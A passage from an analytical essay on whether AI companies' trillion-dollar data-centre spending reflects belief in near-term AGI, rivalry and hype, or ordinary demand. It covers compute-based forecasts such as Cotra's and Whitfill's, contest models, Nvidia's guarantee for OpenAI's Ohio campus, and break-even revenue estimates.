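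In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, which is the raw compute used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, which need compute too. Each improvement also makes the next one harder to find. If compute for experiments grows at a steady rate, the efficiency of algorithms settles into growing at a steady rate as well, in proportion to it. Adding the two effects gives:

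growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Here γ is how strongly the time horizon responds to effective compute, λ is how much extra experiments help, and β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The model treats all three as constants, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. If an agent can do an eight-hour day's work, its time horizon must double 4.4 times to reach a working month, about 167 hours. That takes about two and a half years if each doubling takes seven months, and just over five years if each takes 14.

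Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developers used the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. If γ is constant, a plot of time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should be a straight line with the same slope for both families. A shared slope accounted for about 91% of the variation within the groups they compared, and 95% after they adjusted for how efficiently each model had used its training compute. However, the line flattened somewhat for the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues also inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks, and they don't consider the result decisive.

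They then applied the model to OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, as reported in 2025, in which compute grows at about its historical rate until around 2028 and then more slowly. The model forecasts that agents will succeed half the time at month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 without the slowdown. For agents that succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years, because they reach that level later and more of their progress comes after growth slows. The forecast is mainly illustrative, and OpenAI has changed its plans several times since, but delays this long would matter to anyone expecting AGI this decade.

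Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute is the bottleneck in research, which is an important limitation of their model for this argument. If AI systems could do the researchers' work, and good ideas mattered more than additional experiments, algorithms could improve very quickly without many more chips. Amodei expects AI that is good at coding and research to help produce the next generation of AI. The more progress comes from AI doing this work instead of from more chips, the less the arrival of AGI depends on whether anyone completes a trillion-dollar plan.

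Some researchers doubt that adding compute to current methods will produce AGI. Sarma and colleagues cite the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who argues that language models can't reach human-level intelligence because they lack an internal model of the world and the capacity to plan. In 2024 he expected human-level AI to take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer. On his view, a larger cluster helps mainly by giving researchers room to try other methods. Sarma and colleagues think the most informative evidence will come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more, if the resulting models can handle problems unlike any in their training data.

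### How spending enters the forecasts

The best-known forecast based on compute is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She forecast "transformative AI" rather than AGI. In the AXRP podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra defined transformative AI as software with as much impact as the industrial or agricultural revolution, and in particular software that makes economic growth ten times faster. An economy that now doubles every 25 years would then double every two and a half.

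Cotra first estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. She based these estimates on biology, using for example the amount of computation a human brain performs, or all the computation done by animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution. Then she forecast when a developer could afford that much:

affordable effective compute = money for the largest training run × compute per dollar × efficiency of algorithms

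The first term is willingness to spend. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, a post Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute, describes how Cotra estimated it. Cotra assumed that the largest training run would use $1 billion of compute in 2025. For 2040, she considered how much a leading technology company could raise. Such companies held $50–100 billion in cash and could perhaps borrow up to half their market value, which was about ten times their cash. She concluded that such a company could put hundreds of billions into a project to build transformative AI, with about $100 billion of that paying for compute in the final training run. Growing from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years means doubling about every two years.

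After that, Cotra expected spending to level off at about 1% of the largest economy's GDP, roughly the scale of the Manhattan and Apollo projects, and then to grow with the economy at 3% a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* puts 1% of US GDP in 2021 at $233 billion.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on other questions, predicted some of the inputs to Cotra's model. Hadshar put their median predictions into the model.

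| | Cotra | Superforecasters' inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Time for that cost to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Time for algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Chance that enough compute is affordable by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
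| Median date for transformative AI | 2050 | About 2090 |

The superforecasters' assumption of slower spending growth contributed more than any other input to the 40-year difference, and it was badly wrong. Their figures imply that the largest training run in 2050 would cost only about $300 million. Epoch AI has since estimated that OpenAI spent about $400 million training GPT-4.5, released in early 2025. Defenders of short timelines can fairly say that one well-known reason for expecting transformative AI late in the century failed within three years.

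But spending wasn't the superforecasters' main reason for doubt. Cotra's model gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070 when run with their inputs, but they gave 3.75% when asked directly. They evidently didn't accept that enough compute would produce transformative AI, or that even very capable AI would raise growth so much.

Cotra did much better on money. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares her forecast with later measurements from Epoch AI and finds that she was close on the growth of spending and on compute per dollar, but far off on algorithms. She expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, and they became three times as efficient each year. As a result, she expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the error on algorithms accounts for about three-quarters of the difference.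 Better algorithms have therefore been the biggest reason since 2020 to bring Cotra's date forward, though if Whitfill and colleagues are right, spending on experiments is partly responsible for them.

Cotra's model takes spending as given. Tom Davidson's successor to it, described in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, lets spending respond to progress. As AI automates more work, investors put in more money, which speeds up progress in both algorithms and hardware. In a model like this, a sharp rise in spending is a sign that AGI is getting closer and also speeds its arrival. The sign can mislead, because investors may react to progress that later stalls.

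Davidson's original model put the arrival of AI capable of automating the whole economy at around 2040. In *The Takeoff Speeds Model Predicts We May Be Entering Crunch Time*, Crox (2025) updated the model with Epoch AI's figures for the growth of compute and algorithms, which moved the date to late 2034. He then assumed that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, which brought the date forward to late 2028. He admits that this percentage is hard to ground in data, though it changed the date about as much as the measured growth did.

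If effective compute is growing 10.7-fold a year, a company that doubles the budget of its largest training run reaches any given level of effective compute about three and a half months early. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates the effect of the US government spending $244 billion a year for three years, the same share of GDP as the Apollo programme at its peak. This could fund a training run thousands of times the size of GPT-4's, about two years ahead of the existing trend. Two years is a lot if AGI is close, but it would make little difference to a forecast that is wrong by decades.

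These calculations cover the cost of one training run, which is a small part of what companies spend. According to Crox, GPT-4.5's run cost $400 million, about 6% of the $7 billion OpenAI spent on compute in 2024. A company could double its capex to serve more customers without making its largest model any bigger.

### Why forecasters put so much weight on the years before 2030

Many people who work with these models think that effective compute can't keep growing at its recent pace for much longer. The simplest reason is that training would become too expensive. Crox estimates that spending on frontier training has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If the largest site cost $35.8 billion in 2026 and later record-holders followed that trend, the largest would cost $1.4 trillion in 2030 and $8.7 trillion in 2032, which is more than a quarter of current US GDP.

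Crox expects the trend to fail around 2030, when each leading company would need close to $1 trillion to train and run a generation of models. He thinks companies are unlikely to spend that much unless AI appears very close to AGI. If he is right, a binding commitment by one company to spend that much on one generation would be strong evidence that it believed AGI was very close. No company has made such a commitment. But Crox has previously underestimated what companies will pay. He expected the leading models of 2027 to train in data centres costing about $10 billion, and Colossus 2 had already cost more than three times that by August 2026.

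*Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar date. It argues that funding can't sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Repeating this decade's growth in training compute would then take until about 2050. The essay also predicts that developers will run short of natural training text around the same time. Sarma and colleagues cite similar estimates, in which the supply of high-quality public text runs out between 2026 and 2032, though developers may be able to replace some of it with AI-generated text.

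Construction time is another limit. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger clusters take longer to plan and build, and that investors won't order an enormous one now because they don't know what it will earn. The hardware for the second phase of xAI's first Colossus cluster cost nearly $10 billion. A cluster a thousand times larger would cost at least $10 trillion, and an investor who overestimated its value even slightly would lose a fortune. So companies build in steps, waiting for the results of each before starting the next, and the waits get longer as the clusters grow.

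Aschenbrenner is more optimistic about supply. In *Situational Awareness* he argues that the United States could power a 100 GW cluster with natural gas, using about 1,200 new wells and $100 billion of power plants, if regulation allowed it. He considers chips a smaller obstacle than power. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds his dated accounts of computing and energy more convincing than his political ones. But by Aschenbrenner's own figures, the trend can't continue for long after a 100 GW cluster. He projects that by 2030 all AI computing together would use as much electricity as the United States now produces and need about four times the advanced chip capacity that TSMC, the leading manufacturer, had in 2024. Two years later on his schedule, a single 1,000 GW cluster would need twice the country's current electricity output.

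There are already some signs of slower growth. The estimates for the five largest American builders imply that their capex will rise by only about 37% in 2027, after doubling in 2026. Bengio and colleagues think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow because of shortages of data or energy, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research.

If growth slows around 2030, the chance of AGI in any one year should fall too. Suppose a forecaster has no idea how much effective compute AGI needs, and gives each further tenfold increase an 8% chance of being the one that produces it. Effective compute now grows about tenfold a year, so the four years from 2027 to 2030 get 8% each, or 32% in total.

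If spending after 2030 grew only as fast as the economy, at 3% a year, and a dollar bought 35% more compute each year, the rate Aschenbrenner assumes, compute would grow by 39% a year instead of 3.6-fold. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion, as in Whitfill and colleagues' model, a tenfold increase in compute and algorithmic efficiency combined would take about four years. The probability of AGI arriving would then be about 2% for each year after 2030 and 20% for 2031 to 2040 as a whole, less than for 2027 to 2030.

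This forecaster thinks each year through 2030 is four times as likely to bring AGI as each year after 2030, yet the chance that AGI has arrived doesn't reach 50% until the end of 2039. Two people could share this forecast, and one could say that AGI is most likely to come in the next few years while the other says that it will probably take more than four. The result also depends heavily on the even 8%. Someone who thinks AGI needs at least five more tenfold increases would give it no chance of arriving before 2031.

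In the same example, a collapse in investment that slowed growth to the lower rate at the end of 2027 would cut the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 from 32% to 14% and move the median from 2039 to 2048. Finished data centres would keep running, and laboratories might rent idle chips cheaply, so progress wouldn't stop. But laboratories pay for research with money from investors and customers, so a crash severe enough to halt construction would probably shrink their research budgets too. If companies instead kept up the current pace for one extra year, through 2031, the chance of AGI by the end of 2031 would rise by about six percentage points.

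### How large a cluster AGI would need

In a note to his projections, Aschenbrenner writes that a cluster costing about $100 billion, or less, will pretty likely be enough for AGI. He suggests that the trillion-dollar cluster might train and run superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, or might be needed for AGI if it turns out to be harder than he expects. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* mistakenly describes him as expecting AGI to need a trillion dollars a year, which makes Stargate's $500 billion over four years look far too small. By his actual estimate, one year of Stargate's spending could buy enough compute if it all went into one cluster.

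This makes a trillion-dollar plan harder to interpret. A company might want such a cluster because it expects to have AGI by 2028 and wants to run many copies of it afterwards, or because smaller clusters have disappointed and it now expects AGI to take longer. For the same reason, cancelling a trillion-dollar cluster would not disprove Aschenbrenner's forecast.

A better test of his view would come when the first $100 billion clusters start training models. At Epoch AI's typical costs, $100 billion buys 2.3 to 3.3 GW, depending on how power is measured. Colossus 2 has cost more than a third of $100 billion. OpenAI's planned 10 GW campus in Ohio would become a $100 billion cluster with roughly a third of its capacity in place, if OpenAI used all of that capacity as one training cluster.

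## The case that the plans reflect rivalry and hype

Rivalry and hype are separate explanations for the size of AI spending plans. Rivalry can lead sensible companies to spend more, and sooner, than they would without competitors, so it can explain money they have already spent. Hype inflates an announcement beyond the company's budget or real expectations, and it mainly explains why the headline totals are so much larger than the amounts spent.

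### Why rivals build sooner than a lone company would

David Cahn, an investor at the venture-capital firm Sequoia, argues in *The Game Theory of AI CapEx* that rivalry is driving the spending. He imagines a single company that controls all of AI and knows the technology will matter as much as the internet. Cahn thinks this company would take its time. It could wait for some revenue, see how liquid cooling performs and choose the best places for new power plants. It wouldn't lock in several years of construction at once, because chips and models change quickly. Someone who expects fast progress has even more reason to wait, because once the leading clusters have 100,000 chips, the owners of 25,000-chip clusters have to find another use for them.

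Cahn argues that Amazon, Microsoft and Google are expanding now to defend their cloud-computing market, worth about $250 billion when he wrote. When one of them expands, the others have a reason to match it. Land, power and labour are scarce, so a company that delays may lose them to a rival. Cahn adds that only companies able to survive large write-offs can afford this race, so overbuilding may be a rational defence for the richest ones.

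If Cahn is right, companies' belief in AI determines how much they eventually build, but they are building it this fast because of rivalry. That makes spending weaker evidence of when AGI will arrive, since AGI looks close mostly because of the speed of construction.

Some executives have described their choice in similar terms. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, said in 2024 that the risk of under-investing was "dramatically greater" than the risk of over-investing, according to Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, acknowledged in September 2025 that an AI bubble was possible, and Meta spent $72 billion on capex that year. Neither statement depends on a date for AGI. However, both men were defending heavy spending, and it is easier to justify that by fear of falling behind than by a forecast that could prove wrong.

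Amodei, by contrast, said in February 2026 that if Anthropic bought enough compute to support $1 trillion of revenue and had revenue of only $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. Unlike Alphabet, Anthropic can't absorb a large mistake, so rivalry alone is a weaker explanation for its contracts than for Alphabet's data centres.

Recent spending is consistent with an arms race. In December 2025, Cahn noted in *AI in 2026* that Microsoft and Amazon had pulled back slightly compared with their peers. Both have since raised their spending sharply. But rising customer demand would produce the same pattern.

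Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz modelled races like this in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (1980). In their model, companies compete for an invention, faster research costs more, and the first to finish takes the reward. They showed that competition can push research spending above the level that would be best for society, because each company counts the whole reward as its own gain, even though much of that gain comes from beating a rival who would have made the same invention slightly later.

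Suppose one laboratory is already working on an invention worth $100 billion. A second laboratory could join for $30 billion and have an even chance of finishing first. Its expected winnings of $50 billion exceed the cost, so it joins. But if its work brings the invention forward by only a few months, society has spent $30 billion on a speedup worth $5 billion. Joining was still a sound decision for the second laboratory, and it didn't require any unusual belief about when the invention would arrive.

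AI is not yet a winner-take-all contest. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell competing models, and coming second can be very profitable. A company's incentive to race depends on the difference between what it would earn by winning and what it would earn by losing, which may be much less than the total value of AGI.

### How a small chance of AGI can justify large spending

The economist Gordon Tullock developed a simple model of contests in 1980. Several rivals compete for a prize worth V, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's spending. A rival that spends x when total spending is X can expect a profit of:

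expected profit = V × x/X − x

Each rival keeps spending until another dollar adds exactly one dollar to its expected winnings. An extra dollar raises its chance of winning by (X − x)/X², so it stops when V(X − x)/X² = 1. If there are n equal rivals, X is n times x, and the solution is:

total spending = V(n − 1)/n

spending by each rival = V(n − 1)/n²

Suppose five companies each see a 5% chance that AGI will create a $20 trillion prize for one of them. The expected prize is $1 trillion. Each company spends $160 billion, for a total of $800 billion, and has an equal chance of winning any prize. Its expected winnings are $200 billion, so it expects to come out $40 billion ahead. A company with no rivals could win the same prize by spending almost nothing.

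So five companies that think AGI will probably never pay off can rationally spend $800 billion pursuing it. They would spend the same amount for a 50% chance of a $2 trillion prize, or for a guaranteed $1 trillion prize unrelated to AGI. An outsider who sees only the spending can't tell these cases apart.

The model also has no date. One way to add a date is to value future money less than present money. The table reduces the value of the $20 trillion prize by 10% a year, compounded, and shows the chance of winning it that would keep total spending at $800 billion.

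| When the prize would arrive | Value today of $20 trillion | Chance that gives $800 billion of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | $20.0 trillion | 5% |
| In 5 years | $12.4 trillion | 8% |
| In 10 years | $7.7 trillion | 13% |
| In 20 years | $3.0 trillion | 34% |

The last row is a poor explanation for buying chips, which wear out or become obsolete long before 20 years, though it could explain buying land and power. A company might also buy chips now to keep the customers and researchers it would need in a later race, so even buying short-lived equipment doesn't prove that it expects a short race.

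Actual spending suggests a somewhat higher chance than 5%. The five largest American builders are on course to spend about $1.8 trillion more from 2025 to 2027 than if they had stayed at their 2022 level. If all of that went into a contest between equals, the expected prize would be about $2.25 trillion, equivalent to an 11% chance of $20 trillion or a 45% chance of $5 trillion. If the companies expected to recover half the money from ordinary customers whether or not they won, both chances would halve. Without a separate estimate of the prize, which nobody can yet make well, the calculation is weak evidence of what the companies believe.

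In the earlier example, the strength of the evidence from a spending plan depended on how often a company that did not expect AGI would make the same plan. Tullock's model suggests this would happen often, because rivalry could make a company that gives AGI a one-in-ten chance build almost as much as one that expects it.

### What a company gains from a large announcement

Hype explains announcements better than it explains capex. AI labs pay for much of their compute with investors' money, and an investor is more likely to join a project that seems certain to attract others. Researchers need chips for their experiments, so a lab that appears likely to have the most chips can recruit them more easily. Utilities and equipment makers have more reason to expand for a customer that promises enormous orders.

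The announcements are also aimed at governments. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate at the White House. The Ohio campus needs government cooperation because part of it occupies federal land, at a former uranium-enrichment plant. The press release from Nvidia (2026) promises tens of thousands of jobs, at least 10 GW of new power generation and at least $4.2 billion for the regional grid. Such promises start to earn a company goodwill years before anyone can check whether it has kept them.

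Exaggerating the size of the market can also help attract investment. *Portents Of Doom* (2026), a sceptical blog post, discusses a forecast by SpaceX that its potential market is worth $28.5 trillion, including $22.7 trillion from business applications of AI. The US economy produces about $32 trillion a year. An investor who accepts SpaceX's figure needs only a little confidence in the company to justify a large investment, just as a small chance of a huge prize justifies large spending in Tullock's model.

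Some of the biggest announcements have produced little so far. Evans (2026), an independent technology analyst, wrote that almost none of Stargate's $500 billion seemed to have happened. Another plan, for Wall Street firms to mobilise $500 billion for Nvidia's customers, had not produced any money by 19 November, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in IEEE Techblog's *Will Nvidia’s Retreat from Circular Financing Deals Curtail the AI CAPEX Infrastructure Spending Frenzy?*

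Large announcements can also backfire with investors. Nvidia's shares fell about 4.5% in one day in July 2026 after reports that it might guarantee as much as $250 billion for OpenAI's Ohio site, according to Fortune (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia's $750bn AI deals push its credit default swaps to record* that the price of insuring Nvidia's debt against default reached a record that month, after the company had announced $750 billion of AI deals. At 0.82% a year, that price still implied a low risk of default.

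### How Nvidia helps its customers buy its chips

A supplier that helps its customers pay can make demand for its products look stronger than it would be without that help. Critics call this circular financing. Nvidia's arrangements with OpenAI are the best-documented example.

Nvidia and OpenAI began with a September 2025 letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. In December Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the companies still had only a letter of intent (Roytburg, 2025). By February 2026 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, was calling the $100 billion "never a commitment" (The News International, *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?*, 2026). Nvidia bought $30 billion of OpenAI's shares instead. In August it signed the guarantee for Ohio, capped at $105 billion.

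The Ohio arrangement works like this:

1. SB Energy, which SoftBank owns, raises money to build the campus. OpenAI and SoftBank had already invested $1 billion in it, and Nvidia is adding $1.5 billion, according to Rooprai and Bautzer (2026), in *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*. OpenAI therefore owns part of its own landlord.
2. Nvidia guarantees part of the value of the first 4.25 GW, so lenders have less to fear if OpenAI fails. In return, the site will use only Nvidia's AI chips.
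3. OpenAI leases the campus for 20 years and fills it with Nvidia systems.
4. OpenAI pays for all this with money from customers and investors, and Nvidia is one of the investors.

The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI's rent. It is backing the buildings* compares the guarantee to a car lease in which someone guarantees the car's value when the driver returns it. OpenAI has agreed to repay anything Nvidia has to pay out. The title goes too far, because Nvidia says in *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* that it also supports defined portions of the lease and power payments. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) describes the obligations the same way, citing Nvidia's securities filing.

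Nvidia says this is not circular financing because OpenAI will pay the lease. It has a point, since a guarantee transfers no cash unless OpenAI fails to pay. Nvidia's $30 billion share purchase is closer to circular financing, because OpenAI can spend that money on Nvidia's chips. Even so, Nvidia acknowledges that AI laboratories often lack the credit to secure such sites alone. Without its help, OpenAI would probably have to pay more, build less or wait.

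Nvidia also has good reasons to help that don't depend on AGI. It expects each generation of chips installed in the first 4.25 GW to bring in $150–200 billion. If it kept half of that as profit, it would make at least $75 billion per generation. If it thought there was a one-in-three chance of having to pay the full $105 billion, its expected loss would be $35 billion, so the deal would still look worthwhile after a single generation. Nvidia gains less from the guarantee if it could have sold the same chips to someone else, but it still gets a site that must use its products for 20 years.

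Similar arrangements are common. According to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), the US Federal Reserve reported in its November 2026 review of financial stability that makers of AI chips often guarantee the resale value of chips that customers use as security for loans. The chip makers and large cloud companies also often buy shares in the borrowers. IEEE Techblog cites an estimate by PitchBook that Nvidia has backed nearly a third of the AI start-ups founded since 2023 that are now worth $1 billion or more.

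Huang resigned on 12 November, and his successor may be more cautious. If Nvidia offers less support and its customers then shrink their plans, that will be good evidence that those plans depended on supplier finance. It will be weaker evidence about the largest cloud companies, which Nvidia says secure their own sites.

### How the same dollars appear more than once

Several companies can announce the same project, each describing its own side of the deal. The first phase in Ohio might cost $105 billion for land, buildings and power, the most that Nvidia has agreed to cover, and $175 billion for the first generation of chips, the middle of Nvidia's range.

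| What a company could announce | $ billions |
|---|---|
| SB Energy's construction | 105 |
| OpenAI's rent, if it only repays the construction | 105 |
| OpenAI's spending on chips | 175 |
| Nvidia's sales of the same chips | 175 |
| Nvidia's guarantee | 105 |
| Sum of the announcements | 665 |
| Actual cost of the site and its chips | 280 |

All five announcements would be true, but adding them up would more than double the project's apparent size. The $30 billion that Nvidia invested in OpenAI can also be counted three times, as money OpenAI raised, as money OpenAI spent on compute and as Nvidia's revenue.

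The largest recent total comes from the Federal Reserve, which found more than $3 trillion of obligations at seven technology companies that do not appear on their balance sheets as debt (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*). More than $1 trillion is in leases that have not started, and more than $2 trillion is in purchase contracts and guarantees. The total may overstate what the companies will pay, because the guarantees may never cost them anything. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, called the total a "potential maximum". The Fed wanted to measure how much the companies could lose, and the total is useful for that.

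### Whether spending rose as AGI dates moved later

If companies were spending because they expected AGI soon, they should slow down when the evidence points to a later date. Cahn argued in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*, written after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, that plans for data centres were growing even as prominent researchers became less confident about AGI. He thought the probability of AGI implied by total spending was diverging from the probability implied by scientists' reasoning.

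Cahn's evidence about the scientists was thin, since he cited only three people. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had forecast "a decade of agents", which suggests a later date. Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI founder, had said that the usual method of initial training was finished, but that is a claim about one technique. Altman had predicted a "gentle singularity", which is more about how AGI will feel than when it will come. Sarma and colleagues describe a five-year trend towards earlier dates in surveys and forecasts, though a few months of doubt in 2025 would barely show in it.

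Spending also responds slowly. Cahn estimates that an AI data centre takes about two years to build, so much of the money spent in 2025 resulted from decisions made in 2023 and 2024, before the change of mood he describes. New announcements are a better test because a company can change them immediately. They give his claim some support. In November 2025, after those researchers had expressed their doubts, Altman put OpenAI's commitments at $1.4 trillion.

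The gap didn't last. In December 2025 Cahn predicted that 2026 would bring delays both to data centres and to AGI, which he said the new consensus placed in the 2030s at the earliest. He was partly right about data centres, because Microsoft's suppliers were late, but the big builders still raised their spending plans during the year. He was wrong about expectations for AGI, since by late 2026 Hassabis and Legg were both giving dates before 2030, and Hassabis was moving his nearer.

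Cahn (2026), in *AI's $1.5T Question*, attributes the faster spending of 2026 to AI agents that can work on long tasks. He also sees a clearer way to earn the money back, because Anthropic's annualised revenue had reportedly grown from nothing to $60 billion. In 2026, spending, capabilities and revenue all rose while some prominent AGI forecasts moved earlier. That removes Cahn's best evidence that companies spend without regard to the science, but it doesn't show that beliefs about AGI drove the spending, because revenue alone could have motivated it.

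Cahn also argues that rivalry could delay AGI. High salaries draw researchers out of universities, and large laboratories reward work that produces results within one to three years, so companies put most of their resources into enlarging current models. If AGI needs a new scientific idea, this may make it less likely over the next 10 to 20 years. Cahn gives no measurements to support the argument, and a laboratory with spare chips can try more ideas as well as larger models. But a forecaster who assumes that every extra dollar brings AGI closer should consider that rivalry could delay it.

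### Apple and China

Apple is the obvious example of a rich technology company that has stayed out of the race. Its accounts show about $13 billion of capex in the year to September 2025, compared with $91 billion at Alphabet in the calendar year. In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) used a language model to read companies' annual reports and score how deeply they had adopted AI. Since 2023, Apple has been the only one of the seven best-known American technology giants without the top score. Yu and colleagues also found that the surge in capex is confined to fewer than six of the more than 500 companies they studied.

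Apple's restraint fits the rivalry explanation, because Apple has no large cloud business to protect and can buy AI from others. It also fits the belief explanation if Apple's leaders think AGI is further away, though their doubts would be weaker evidence because they probably know less about the most advanced models than leaders at OpenAI or Google do. If AGI were about to take over most of the economy, Apple's existing business would be at risk too, so its leaders must either doubt that this will happen soon or expect to be able to buy what they need when it does.

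Chinese companies are a less useful comparison because American export controls and limited domestic production restrict how many advanced chips they can get. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. The size of China's sites mostly reflects what its companies could buy, so it is weak evidence of whether they expect AGI soon. Evans gives the shortage of Nvidia chips as part of the reason that China's technology giants had been missing from the boom. He also notes reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was considering raising its capex from $25 billion to as much as $70 billion in 2026 while arranging a chip deal with the American company Qualcomm. A company considering such an increase was probably not holding back because it doubted the technology.

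### What rivalry and hype leave unexplained

Companies race only for a prize they think is real, so even a race is evidence of belief, but the prize doesn't have to be AGI. It could be the cloud market. Suppose the $250 billion market that Cahn described earns a 30% profit and investors value it at 20 times that profit, or $1.5 trillion. In Tullock's model, five equal rivals who each thought the whole market was at stake would together spend $1.2 trillion on it, two-thirds of the extra $1.8 trillion from 2025 to 2027. That is probably too high, because few cloud companies can expect to win or lose everything. But the market has grown since Cahn wrote, and losing even part of it would be expensive.

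The other, stronger reply is that no company needs to spend this much for publicity. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $515 billion in nine months. Sarma and colleagues describe such investment as informed bets by people with "skin in the game", meaning that they lose money if they are wrong. The largest builders now borrow more instead of relying on their own cash. Across the industry, companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing in 2026 by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. They have to repay that money whatever happens to AI, so borrowing doesn't make the spending look any more like publicity.

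Hype can still affect construction indirectly. AI laboratories can place larger orders when investors are enthusiastic, and cloud companies then spend money to fill those orders. Some of the cloud companies' capex may therefore depend on optimism about the laboratories, even if those companies make no exaggerated claims.

Meta is the hardest case for both explanations. It expects capital expenditure of $135–145 billion in 2026, and because it has no cloud business like Amazon's or Microsoft's, its spending is harder to attribute to competition for cloud customers. But Meta also uses AI to choose the posts and advertisements that billions of people see, so Cahn's 2025 claim that only the pursuit of AGI could explain its spending was too strong. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so any belief about AGI that the spending reflects is largely his.

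## The case that ordinary demand explains the spending

A cloud company that can rent out every new chip immediately has good reason to buy more, whatever its leaders think about AGI. *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud* (Sean, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the three largest cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, were struggling to add capacity as fast as customers signed up for it. On this view, companies are building data centres because people will pay for AI that falls short of AGI, such as software that writes code or answers routine emails. Whether those payments justify the spending depends on how much the equipment has to earn.

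### What a trillion dollars of equipment has to earn

The owner of a data centre has to recover the value that the equipment loses each year (depreciation) and also earn a return on the money invested:

yearly profit needed = capital × (share of value lost each year + required return)

If $1 trillion of capital loses 25% of its value a year and investors require a 15% return, the owners need $400 billion a year in profit before depreciation, which is revenue minus running costs such as electricity and staff. Employers around the world pay roughly $50 trillion a year in wages, so $400 billion is about 0.8% of the total. AI could plausibly be worth that much by making existing workers slightly faster.

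The requirement falls if chips last longer or investors accept less.

| Yearly profit needed on $1 trillion | 15% return | 10% return | 8% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loses 25% of its value a year | $400 billion | $350 billion | $330 billion |
| Lasts five years (loses 20%) | $350 billion | $300 billion | $280 billion |
| Lasts six years (loses 16.7%) | $317 billion | $267 billion | $247 billion |

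A whole data centre probably loses less than 25% of its value a year, because the building and power equipment outlast the chips. On its July earnings call, Microsoft (2026) reported that about two-thirds of its quarterly capex went on short-lived assets, mainly processors. If those lose 25% a year and everything else loses 5%, the average is about 18%, and a trillion-dollar investment has to earn $333 billion a year to return 15%.

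However, the companies are spending much more than a trillion dollars. By Wachter and Wachter's figures, the five largest American builders will have bought about $2.45 trillion of buildings and equipment between 2024 and 2027, of which about $1.67 trillion will remain after depreciation. To cover 25% annual depreciation and a 15% return, those remaining assets must earn about $667 billion a year, or 1.3% of world wages.

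Under less demanding assumptions of 15% depreciation and an 8% return, the requirement is about $480–500 billion. It falls by only about a quarter, even though the combined rate drops from 40% to 23%, because slower depreciation leaves more capital on which to earn a return.

### Why break-even estimates differ so much

Goldman Sachs strategists led by Ryan Hammond estimated in September 2026 that the same five companies would need about $300 billion of yearly AI revenue to break even, according to Al Bayan's *1.2 تريليون دولار إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي في 2027* (2026). That is less than half of $667 billion, even though revenue must also cover running costs.

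Most of the gap comes from what the two figures include. A company that breaks even earns no return, and removing the 15% return from the larger calculation lowers the result to $417 billion. The larger calculation also counts all capex, though Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) cautions that not all of it is for AI. Al Bayan doesn't give Goldman's method, but a simple calculation comes close to Goldman's figure. The five companies' spending above their 2022 level totals about $1.9 trillion from 2024 to 2027, or about $310 billion a year if spread evenly over six years.

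The strategists also estimated that users would have to spend about $1 trillion a year on AI applications for the companies to earn strong returns. That figure is closer to the $667 billion than it looks, because users' money has to pay for more than data centres. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was 1.72 times its spending on compute and infrastructure, according to Sacra, so about 58 cents of each dollar of revenue went to those costs. If that were typical, users would have to spend about $1.15 trillion for data centre owners to receive $667 billion, plus enough to cover the owners' running costs.

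Cahn uses a quicker rule, which is to double what companies spend on chips to cover a data centre's other costs, then double it again because businesses selling AI services need a gross margin of about 50%. So $150 billion of chips in a year requires $600 billion of revenue. The rule works for an industry that buys about the same amount every year. When purchases are doubling, it overstates the revenue needed now, because most of the chips will be used for years to come.

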